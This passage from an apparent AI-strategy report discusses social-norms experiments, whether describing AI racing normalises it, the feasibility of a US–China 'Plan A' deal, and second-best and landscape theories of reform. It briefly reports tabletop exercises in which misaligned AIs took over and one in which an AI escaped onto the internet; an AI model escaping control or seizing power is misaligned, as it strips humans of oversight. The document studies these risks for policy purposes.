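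Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested whether a sign of approval could prevent the harm. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on the doors giving each household's use and the neighbourhood average. On a random half of the notes, they also drew a happy face if the household used less than the average or a sad face if it used more.

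Households that had been using less than average and got only the figures increased their use by 0.89 kilowatt-hours a day, from 10.38 to 11.27. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect. Those that also got a happy face increased their use by only 0.24, which was not statistically significant. About three weeks later, the increases were 0.98 and 0.10.

Schultz and colleagues were probably too confident in concluding that the face had removed the boomerang effect. Every household got a note, so some of the increase may have been unusually low users drifting back towards their normal level. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two kinds of note more reliable, but a significant increase with one and an insignificant increase with the other don't prove that the notes had different effects. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics gives p ≈ 0.15 for the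 difference in the first week and p ≈ 0.04 for the later period. This is some evidence, but not a lot, that the face reduced the boomerang effect.

Later results are mixed. Kuang, Delea and colleagues (2020), in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*, cite a study in which students who drank little did not drink more after learning how much others drank. Meinrenken, Abrol and colleagues (2021), in *Residential electricity conservation in response to auto-generated, multi-featured, personalized eco-feedback*, did find the effect among 36 residents of a New York apartment building. Comparisons with neighbours led residents who had recently used more than the neighbours' average to use less, and those who had used less to use more. They interpret this as people moving towards the norm. But they also cite a study by Hunt Allcott with tens of thousands of participants, in which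 signs of approval made no significant difference to whether low users increased their consumption. FORRT's atlas of replications, *Social norms and energy conservation*, lists one replication of Allcott's study, with a mixed outcome.

If Meinrenken and colleagues are right, even an accurate comparison of AI companies' safety practices could give the worst companies a reason to improve and the best ones a reason to relax.

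Experiments in hotels give a little more support to combining description with approval. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* recounts an American study, with almost 400 observations per condition, in which telling guests that others reused their towels did nothing by itself, but adding that guests considered saving energy important changed behaviour. However, in a two-part study from 2024, *They approve but they don't act*, the second part did not replicate the first part's result about messages of approval. The messages reliably changed what people believed about others, but had no consistent direct effect on how persuaded they were.

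That last finding matters for AI because a forecast of racing does harm by changing what companies expect their rivals to do. A company only has to believe the forecast to be affected by it, even if it doesn't admire its rivals or feel that racing is normal. Warnings can also make people think a behaviour is more common. Cialdini and colleagues describe a programme in which schoolchildren practised resisting pressure from classmates to drink, and came away believing that drinking was more common than they had previously thought.

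People also come to accept things because they have happened. In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin published three field studies comparing attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. People in San Francisco rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more once it was in force, and people in Ontario did the same with a restriction on smoking. Americans rationalized Donald Trump's presidency more in the days after the inauguration than in the days before. People already knew these changes were coming, so new descriptions are unlikely to explain the shift. Laurin couldn't assign people at random to live under a ban, and the studies measured attitudes only over days. Still, they suggest that some of the acceptance people blame on describing a plan may come from living with it. AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, and people may get used to that however strategists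 describe it.

### Do experts react in the same way?

None of these experiments involved AI or experts. The participants mostly made small, quick choices about a piece of wood or a towel. A company deciding whether to pause has billions of dollars at stake, so one calm paragraph in a strategy document is unlikely to change its decision much. That paragraph is more likely to influence a young researcher who, like the hotel guest, has a smaller choice to make, such as whether to work for that company or whether signing a call for a pause would look foolish.

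Experts can read the caveats and argue back, which should give them some protection. But AI safety is a small field, and they get much of their sense of what is normal from one another. Shlegeris, for example, knew the relevant arguments as well as almost anybody and still came to regard a 10–20% chance of catastrophe as fairly low, though his is only one case.

Experts can also misread the conditions attached to a claim. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, wrote in an Alignment Forum post that very good policies, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. An informed reader commented that this seemed wild, partly because not every company would adopt such a policy. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", and that he had tried to emphasise that voluntary policies were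 no substitute for it. The misunderstanding came to light only because the reader asked, and politicians who hear a one-line summary probably won't ask.

The reader's role may matter more than the reader's expertise. The signs in the Petrified Forest were for visitors, who could steal wood. Telling the park's rangers that many visitors took wood would have given them a reason to put up fences. A description of AI companies' plans can likewise encourage another company to race and alarm a legislator enough to stop the race. Public documents reach both, so their net effect depends on who reads them and what those people can do.

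Asking readers whether a description influenced them isn't enough to show whether it did. After the experiment, the park's managers kept their signs about the scale of the thefts because visitors had told rangers that such information would make them less likely to steal. Those visitors may have been right about themselves, but people often misjudge what influences them.

### What authors can do

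People can criticise a plan only if its followers describe it, so staying silent to avoid normalizing a bad plan also shields it from criticism. Barnes and Greenblatt could show Shlegeris his mistake partly because he had said what he thought companies should do, and METR's readers could object to its wording because METR had published it. Kovarik wrote down his own plan for a similar reason. Silence also doesn't stop the people who carry out a bad plan from getting used to it by working on it every day.

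Authors can state both the policy they would like and the one they think is feasible. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano supported scaling policies but also said that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly further. He added that such a pause would have other significant drawbacks and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. Karnofsky, who was trying to get companies to adopt scaling policies, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He was less sure about a partial pause.

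One reader of Christiano's post wanted people to publicise the point about a pause as widely as possible, because the public would take "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was perfectly safe. A second objected that causes suffer when scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy, and compared this to making climate scientists call for an end to capitalism. A third replied that saying a policy would solve the problem isn't the same as endorsing it, and that authors can put the ideal and the practical policy in the same statement. The second reader thought this was too much nuance for the general public. The third then settled for including the point in every scaling policy and every detailed regulatory proposal, so that everyone with significant influence on policy would know about it.

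This narrower version seems right, and it prevents a confusion that the commenters identified. Someone may reject a pause because it is unlikely to happen or because it would go badly if it did. Politicians who hear only that experts don't support a pause can't tell which reason the experts have, though they could address the first by making a pause more likely.

People can say which policy they think is ideal and still campaign for a more practical one. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post described a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more realistic. That is dishonest only if the person hides the preference for $20. Some critics of scaling policies wanted little more than that kind of openness. In the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, one wrote that they would have been more sympathetic if supporters had said that a moratorium would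 be great and that a scaling policy might be nice in the meantime.

The experiments give moderate support to placing a clear judgment right next to the description. "Companies should not do this" is probably better than a remark that the plan isn't ideal, since in the forest experiment the sign with "don't" worked much better than the sign with a gentler request. The judgment should come early, because readers and journalists will ignore whatever is in a footnote. Shlegeris's preface helps people who read the transcript, but it came too late for the people in the room. No experiment has tested whether giving the risk under both plans keeps the worse one from becoming the reference point, but doing so would add only a sentence. Shlegeris could have said that his plan carried a 10–20% risk and that the world should aim for 1%.

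Authors can also be precise about how common the behaviour is. Fewer than 5% of visitors to the Petrified Forest stole wood, but the park's signs put the losses at 14 tons a year, which made theft sound normal. Similarly, "the world is racing to build superintelligence" misdescribes what a handful of companies are doing. If few companies are holding back but the number is growing, that is worth mentioning too. In a 2018 review of their experiment, Schultz and colleagues cite some evidence that a small but fast-growing minority can motivate people.

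Expressing disapproval does little to make a forecast of racing less harmful, because a company that reads "your rival will race, and this is terrible" still learns that its rival will race. Forecasters can reduce the harm by adding what would change the forecast. In the example with the 57% threshold, the company needs to know whether its rival would hold back if confident that others would too. A forecaster who thinks the rival would hold back under that condition should say so as prominently as the forecast. Companies can help by publishing the conditions under which they would stop and letting outsiders check whether they keep to them.

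## Whether ideal plans can be carried out

A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop is relying on a condition that critics of Plan A think nobody will ever meet. They call plans like it infeasible, and people use that word for at least four different claims:

- The plan is impossible, because it would fail even if everybody wanted it.
- The plan is unenforceable, because governments could sign it but couldn't catch or punish cheats.
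- Governments are unlikely to agree to it, because no terms would satisfy all of them.
- Governments are unlikely to agree to it yet, though they might after a crisis or an election.

People should drop a plan that is impossible. If a plan can't be enforced, engineers may be able to find better ways to check compliance. If governments would reject every version of a plan, its supporters need a different one. If only the timing is wrong, they should get the original plan ready for a better time.

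People often argue for one of these claims and then draw a conclusion that needs another. The blog Astral Codex Ten parodies this in the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a pause that each side can verify. The opponent replies that China would race ahead while America paused alone. The supporter asks whether the worry is that China would refuse, that it would sign and then cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI. Each worry would need its own answer, but the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The opponent is a caricature, so the dialogue isn't evidence of how often real debates go this way.

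Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds Plan A's politics naive because he thinks Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres in their country. He may be right about the voters, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments could carry out Plan A without that part, at greater risk. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours suggested that Plan A requires verification technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that the two governments could start today by sending people into the data centres to check by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. This would be possible but very expensive, because the chips couldn't serve customers in the meantime.

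Supporters can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a plan is politically feasible because compliance can be checked. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation that the policy depends on. Showing that inspectors could find the chips helps a little, because governments are more willing to sign agreements they can check, but it doesn't prove that anyone will send inspectors.

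### Multiplying the steps

When Marius Hobbhahn first read Plan A, he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. Kokotajlo himself lists three parts that seem unlikely: reaching a major deal with China, making companies go much slower than they could, and achieving total research transparency, which he guesses is the least likely.

Sceptics can turn this into a calculation. Suppose Plan A needs four things to happen: the American government seeks a deal, China accepts, the verification works, and both countries agree to open up their research. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all four is

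0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

But the steps probably aren't independent, since an alarming AI incident could make all of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an incident, and that each step has an 80% chance if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 20.6%

This is more than three times as high, although nobody has become more optimistic about any single step. A sceptic who asks experts about each step separately and multiplies their answers will miss the difference.

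Steps can also work against each other. Alexander expects China to accept a deal because it is losing the race, but the further ahead America is, the less reason America may see to stop. The plan's true chance of success could then be lower than the product of the steps' chances. A crisis may also create political will for something other than the plan. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that an American government frightened by AI might take over the companies instead, which is easier to explain to voters than a treaty with China. The same reader doubts that politicians will connect AI with China.

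Hobbhahn later decided that his first reaction had been a mistake. He had taken the number of unlikely steps as a sign that the plan was unrealistic, but it could equally be a sign that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan anyone has. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate of how likely a plan is to happen. People still have to compare that with the alternatives, because a plan can be both unrealistic and the best available.

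### The authors' own odds

Friedman reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually put its chance of adoption between 3% and 15%. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range of 5% to 20%, perhaps because it also includes deals that only resemble Plan A.

Kokotajlo became more optimistic soon after publication. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and had lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. In *AI 2040*, Plan D means racing as fast as possible, whether or not a few staff inside a company are worried. Kokotajlo said he was encouraged by a petition in which about a thousand AI company employees asked for the government to be able to slow AI down and to coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic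 had more or less endorsed the petition, which he took as a suggestion to avoid Plan D.

Kokotajlo changed his mind much more about the race than about the deal. Plan D lost ten percentage points, and Plan A gained only three of them. The other seven went to other outcomes, such as a short slowdown that keeps America ahead.

A deal also has to last. Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 18% chance of adoption, this gives about a 9% chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it in good order for a decade. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that, among past agreements, the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

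Friedman sees these numbers as a serious problem for the plan, but a deal can be useful even if it eventually fails. If the risk of breakdown is the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year, and the deal would last for about seven of the ten years on average. Those years would be worth a lot if researchers used them well and the breakdown didn't leave the world worse off than before.

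### Could half a plan be worse than none?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause on AI development would probably backfire. Belrose distinguished the pause that advocates would choose from the one that governments would probably impose if the advocates succeeded. Belrose expected the government version to leave out some countries, so research would move to places with looser rules, and the least cautious researchers would move with it. In the countries that did pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no better than GPT-4.

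Belrose also expected governments to pause the training of AI models but not the improvement of chips. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. AI could then advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

Belrose thought that a global pause was unlikely, and also that it would do harm if it happened, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Belrose kept the two claims separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

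People made similar arguments against Plan A in 2026. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned from pausing AI in 2023 about how to make Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe. Thomas Larsen replied that Plan A's long pause comes late, so researchers would have very capable models to study. This answers Belrose's point about GPT-4, but pausing late worsens the build-up of computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times faster. If going from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, then after the deal broke down it might take four months with ten times the computing power, or five weeks with a hundred times.

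He expects that if Plan A failed, the world would be no worse off than it would be without a deal, because the countries would destroy the new chips and scientists would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. This outcome depends on governments adopting the parts of the plan that make failure less dangerous.

The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with America and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in a recent one, the players limited computing power without requiring transparency. Too few researchers could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress for several years. Then a new American administration let companies race ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this sort of thing happened about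 twice.

Greenblatt is more optimistic. He thinks Plan A would still work reasonably well if governments carried it out badly or only in part, as long as they kept strong verification and transparency. The exercises are compatible with his view, since the players had dropped the transparency. They are weak evidence about what governments would do, because they were games rather than experiments and the AI Futures Project designed them. But they suggest that campaigners should worry about which parts a compromise removes. The part Kokotajlo thinks governments are least likely to accept is one of the two Greenblatt considers essential.

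### Planning for a comfortable world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against a related kind of wishful thinking in a 2022 essay usually known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity's chances of survival were already very poor, and he imagined somebody arguing that they should act as if their clever scheme would work, because everyone would die anyway if it didn't. Yudkowsky thought this person was planning for an imaginary world rather than the real one. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because people had kept working within the uncomfortable reality until something went unexpectedly well, and were ready to take advantage of it.

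The danger grows with each convenient assumption, and people may not notice, because each one seemed tolerable when they made it.

Plan A could tempt people to make comfortable assumptions, since in its scenario the American government makes only good choices. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have made that mistake, as he told 80,000 Hours that, all things considered, he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time. People who plan around the likely course can make comfortable assumptions too, as Shlegeris did about how sensibly Magma would handle alignment.

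Yudkowsky's warning doesn't rule out preparing for an unlikely opportunity. A useful check is whether the preparation would still be useful if the opportunity never came. Monitoring devices for data centres pass this test, because a single country could use them to enforce its own rules. Plan A's supplement on governing space is useful in far fewer futures. According to Alexander, it discusses what kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

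### Political will in 2026

Governments and companies did several things in 2026 that would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI later limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. So the US government can use existing law to stop a leading company from offering a model.

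But Anthropic's models were back on 1 July, after 19 days. Plan A requires openness about AI research as well as years of restraint, and the government has been secretive. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of their arrangement for examining new models. The June order is good evidence that the government can restrain companies, but weak evidence that it wants the kind of restraint Plan A requires.

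Pressure from inside the industry has grown. In July, nearly 1,400 tech employees called on the government to start planning a coordinated slowdown, according to Platformer. Soon afterwards, reporters in Congress asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House. In remarks collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, he rejected the word but said he had talked about the need to "pace" AI as it becomes more capable. He was also open to mandatory testing before release, though he said the "right version matters a lot".

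On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

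Kaplan objects that this particular limit would be hard to enforce, a problem that is easier to fix than a refusal to accept any limit. Two companies that compete fiercely are now discussing how to measure a limit, but neither has agreed to a number at which it would stop. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September isn't binding. The discussion will be stronger evidence of political will once a limit requires someone to give something up.

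The November midterm elections are also mixed evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. But AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and a bill would still need Trump's signature. In Plan A's scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The midterms are consistent with a trend in that direction, but AI doesn't yet matter that much to voters.

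Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Smuggling under today's export controls doesn't show that Plan A's inspectors would fail, because Plan A would track chips much more closely and with China's help. But it does suggest that the inspectors would have to find some chips missing from the sales records.

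There is less evidence about China. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue says that low-level discussions with Chinese scientists have been fairly successful, and that Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI's risks, though nothing very strong. But scientists can't commit their government to anything. Two commentators quoted by Mowshowitz doubt that the governments could agree on terms, because they think China won't sign a deal that keeps it behind and America will insist on staying ahead. Kokotajlo says that America keeps its lead in computing power throughout Plan A, even with the enforced tie, and that China may find that lead hard to accept. Mowshowitz concedes that finding acceptable terms will be difficult at best, but points out that many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible until the two sides signed.

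Kokotajlo prefers to regulate American companies first, partly because doing so would make the offer to China more believable. A government that proposes a slowdown is easier to take seriously if it has already restricted its own companies than if it is still racing. Regulating at home first would also bring some of the benefits sooner, in case AI advances faster than negotiations.

Political will may arrive too late. In three or four of the AI Futures Project's exercises, governments agreed to shut AI development down and rebuild it more safely, but only after an AI had escaped and was moving between computers on the internet.

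### Two ways of being wrong

People who believe a plan is infeasible put less effort into it, which can make their belief come true, as in the example of the ninety people who would back a deal only if they expected others to. People who wrongly believe a plan is feasible can spend years on a treaty that no government will sign, instead of helping the companies that will build powerful AI. If there is no treaty, pessimists can cite that as evidence that one was never possible, and optimists can cite it as evidence that too few people tried.

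Kokotajlo thinks people in Washington know very well what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years, after AI has changed things. Asking officials whether they support Plan A therefore won't settle whether it can be carried out. A more informative question, asked in private, is whether they would support it if China and the leading companies had already agreed. If many say yes, low expectations are a large part of the obstacle, and more effort could help. If most would still refuse, campaigners should look for different terms.

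People can also learn from actual attempts. The employees' petition won endorsements from two leading companies within weeks, which suggests that at least some of the earlier silence was because nobody had asked. But an endorsement commits a company to little. If campaigns keep growing through 2027 and companies still accept no limit that delays a model, optimists should lower their estimates of whether ideal plans can be carried out. Pessimists should raise theirs if a binding law passes, or if a company stops at an agreed limit while a rival is close behind.

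The next serious incident will provide evidence too. If restrictions outlast the news coverage and governments extend them to other companies, that will suggest that crises can create lasting political will. If everything returns to normal in 19 days again, supporters of Plan A shouldn't count on a crisis to create the support they need.

It will be hard to tell whether China would accept a deal unless America offers one. In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios for the racing plans, talks failed because America wouldn't let China check its compliance. America could test China's willingness by offering to let Chinese inspectors into one of its data centres in exchange for access to one in China. If China refused, that would be good evidence that a deal is out of reach for now. If it accepted, the inspectors could start finding out whether verification works.

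## When small improvements do not lead to the best outcome

If China refused to exchange inspectors, supporters of a deal would have to settle for smaller steps, at least for a while. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether people can choose such steps well without knowing where the steps should eventually lead. These theorists were writing about other subjects, so the applications of their models to AI are illustrations, except where the report names an AI writer who made the argument.

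### Comparing two options without a perfect one

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can tell which of two options is better without knowing what a perfect society would look like. In a passage quoted by La Vie des idées, he points out that knowing Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Similarly, people can judge that a 60-day wait before using new models for AI research is safer than Anthropic's 14-day one, even if they disagree about Plan A.

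Sen (2016) adds in *Reason and Justice* that a sensible choice doesn't always require a best option. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose x and y are both better than z, but after careful thought nobody can rank x against y or call them equally good. Then x and y are both maximal but not optimal, and it is reasonable to choose either. Sen recalls the fable of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better, even though either would have saved it.

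Many people who worry about AI are in a similar position. They think Plan A and a long halt would both be better than the current race, but can't rank the two. By Sen's reasoning, they can support either one without waiting to settle the question. But this assumes that one person is making the choice. If half of them campaign for Plan A and the other half for a halt, they may get neither.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen in *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2010). He accepted that people can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest, but pointed out that a climber who wants to reach the highest peak needs to know where it is. The easiest way up may lead to a lower summit with no route on to the highest one. Likewise, a reform can make a society more just today but make perfect justice harder to reach.

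This can happen because of the order in which people do things. Suppose a government starts licensing AI developers, and only the richest companies can afford to comply. Oversight improves, but the remaining companies may become powerful enough to block a later treaty. But the licensing office would also employ people who know how to inspect AI companies, which would make a treaty easier. Knowing that a treaty is the goal doesn't settle which effect is larger. Simmons's climber needs to know the route as well as the location of the summit, and for AI, knowing the route depends mostly on forecasts.

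### The theorem of the second best

Reforms can also interfere with each other whatever order they come in. The best possible outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. The theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, shows that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

A factory that pollutes provides a simple example. Suppose one company is the only seller of a chemical. If it sells q tonnes, buyers will pay £(14 − q) per tonne. Each tonne costs £2 to make and does £4 of harm to the neighbours. The net benefit to everyone, which is the chemical's value to buyers minus the production costs and the harm, is

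W = (14q − q²/2) − 2q − 4q = 8q − q²/2

The best outcome requires two things: competition between sellers, and a £4 tax that makes them pay for the pollution.

| Conditions met | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | £30 |
| Competition only | 12 | £24 |
| Pollution tax only | 4 | £24 |
| Both | 8 | £32 |

The monopolist charges a high price, which happens to limit the pollution. Introducing competition alone makes the chemical so cheap that people buy far too much of it. The tax alone further reduces the monopolist's sales, which are already too low. Either reform on its own does £6 of damage, but the two together bring a benefit of £2.

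Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is about optimization in general, so it can apply outside economics, wherever people have to trade off several criteria. He quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce may, if none is available, prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the three ideal features.

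Wiens also warns that political theorists apply the theorem too freely. Some obstacles to an ideal give no reason to depart from the rest of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains that it is still right to meet the remaining conditions when both their value and the limits on achieving them are separable from the condition that fails. Protecting model weights from theft probably comes close to such a case. Thieves could misuse stolen weights with or without a treaty between governments, so a company need not wait for a treaty before improving its security.

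By contrast, Nora Belrose's argument that a pause on training would backfire if governments limited training but not chips has the same structure as the factory example, although Belrose doesn't make the comparison with the theorem. Tom Davidson's worry about "dry tinder" under Plan A is similar. The theorem shows only that half of a good policy *can* be worse than nothing, so both arguments also depend on facts such as how fast chips would improve and how likely the pause is to break down.

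It also assumes that the missing condition can never be met. A pause on training could give governments time to negotiate limits on chips, and the dangerous period with a pause but no chip limits would then be temporary. Campaigners for a pause therefore need some idea of how long that period would last.

### What to do when the ideal is no guide

Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, argues that people need not work out the best arrangement of the whole system before changing part of it. He says that he and Lancaster meant the theorem as a purely negative result: people should not use the conditions of the ideal as a guide to piecemeal reform. If he had thought that policy meant finding the best overall arrangement or else doing nothing, he "would never have given policy advice to anyone". He agrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for example, that governments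 should tax heavy polluters without first working out the tax's complicated effects on the rest of the economy.

Lipsey recommends leaving a policy alone when policymakers have no idea which direction of change would help. He assumes that benefits fall ever more steeply as a policy moves away from its best setting in either direction. Suppose a policy now produces a benefit of 10, and a small change would raise this to 11 in one direction or lower it to 8 in the other. Picking a direction at random gives an expected benefit of (11 + 8)/2 = 9.5, which is worse than leaving the policy alone.

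Advice on whether to train models on more or less writing about alignment may have been close to this situation, since many researchers have changed sides, according to Rohin Shah. If people can't tell which is safer, they have little reason to press companies to do either. Most proposals for marginal improvements are easier to judge. For example, researchers can at least test whether monitoring catches an AI that misbehaves. But they also have to test for the proposal's other effects, since in the factory example, anyone who looked only at prices would have thought competition was a great success.

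Lipsey objects more broadly to using a fixed optimum as a guide. He argues that in an economy where technology keeps changing, some of the "distortions" that economists want to remove are what drive growth. Similarly, an AI strategy designed for the models of 2026 may be wrong for those of 2030, even if every part of it is in place.

### Gaus's landscape

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus developed Simmons's mountains into a formal model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each point on his landscape is a way of organizing society, and its height is how just that society would be. Similar societies lie close together.

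In a reply to commentators on the book, Gaus (2018) gives the example of a society that has to organize four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else, an arrangement that scores 50 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, markets handle only private goods and people vote on the rest.

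Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to the ideal, but its score could fall to 40, because markets would still set incomes and rich people might control the votes. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would take the society further from the ideal, but might raise its score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It is between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and pursuing the ideal, according to a definition quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017).

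How often people face this choice depends on how strongly the parts of a society affect each other. Gaus borrows a model from Stuart Kauffman, who studied how genes combine to make an organism fit. If each gene contributes separately, the landscape has a single peak, and every step up leads towards it. If every gene affects all the others, two organisms that differ by one gene can have unrelated fitness, and the landscape has many lesser peaks. Gaus thinks political institutions interact so much that some conflict between local improvement and the ideal is almost certain.

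A row of five positions is enough to show the problem:

3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 9

Someone who starts at 3 and takes only upward steps will move to 5 and stop, because both neighbouring positions are lower. To reach 9, they have to go down through 4 and 2.

Whether the journey is worth it depends on the chance p of completing it. Suppose a traveller who fails is stuck at 2. Leaving 5 is then worthwhile, ignoring the time spent in the valley, if

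9p + 2(1 − p) > 5

which means if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

Gaus adds that people judge distant positions least reliably, since they have never lived in anything like them. Suppose the traveller realises that the last position is equally likely to be worth 9 or 4. Its expected value is then 6.5, and the journey is worthwhile only if the chance of completing it is above two thirds. The problem is worse if the traveller chose this destination because it looked the highest of many distant peaks, since the peak that looks highest is often one they have overestimated. Gaus also expects people's idea of the ideal to change as they approach it, and says they may even spot it in the "rear-view mirror", having already passed it.

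Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* reports that Gaus therefore considers Sen "more right than wrong". Some defenders of ideals reply that people often work out what they ultimately want by dealing with the problems in front of them, so they seldom have to choose between pursuing an ideal and solving immediate problems. The AI Futures Project's smaller proposals partly support this, since tracking chips would be useful now and is also a step towards Plan A.

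### Plan A on the landscape

The row of positions can represent the choice between improving the race and seeking Plan A. The race as it is has a value of 3, and a race in which companies monitor their AIs closely and test them for deception, as Shlegeris proposed, has a value of 5. The next two positions, the valley, are a half-built deal in which governments have slowed AI research but computing power is piling up and the research is still secret. A working Plan A has a value of 9. No one writing about AI proposed these numbers, but in an AI Futures Project exercise, a deal without transparency ended in an AI takeover, which gives some reason to believe that a half-built deal would be worse than the improved race.

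Kokotajlo expects a failed Plan A to leave the world no worse off than no deal, so he would call the valley shallower. If failure leads back to 3 instead of 2, the chance of success the plan needs falls from 43% to one third. People who support an ideal plan can therefore strengthen their case by making failure less harmful, even if they can't make success more likely. They can also look for a route that avoids some of the descent. Regulating American companies first, as Kokotajlo now prefers, might do this, since each step could bring its own benefits.

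Gaus's point about distance is a stronger objection to the later parts of Plan A than to the earlier ones. Engineers can test monitoring equipment in one data centre next year, but nobody can test how the world would hand authority to AIs around 2040, after a decade of extraordinary growth. Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts suggest that even good forecasters do little better than chance when predicting much more than five or ten years ahead. So governments have better reason to begin the deal than to commit now to all its later stages. They could also favour steps they can learn from and easily reverse, such as rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

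But the landscape is fixed, so a traveller who stops at 5 stays at 5, whereas a company that keeps the same safeguards while its AI becomes more capable will probably become less safe. The likely course also leads to a world nobody has lived in, where AIs design their successors at full speed, so forecasts of it deserve as much suspicion as forecasts of Plan A. Gaus's argument favours local improvement when people understand the situations close to their own well, and in AI that may be true for only a year or two ahead.

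### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Gaus's traveller can walk through the valley alone, but an AI developer's best move often depends on what its rival does. In the earlier example, a company would hold back only if it was confident enough that its rival would too. Small improvements can change how confident it needs to be. The table reworks that example with new invented numbers for how much the first developer values each outcome. The second developer values its own outcomes in the same way.

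| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 6 | 4 |

Both developers like a joint pause best, but neither gains by being the only one to leave a joint race. Game theorists call this a coordination game. With q again as the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

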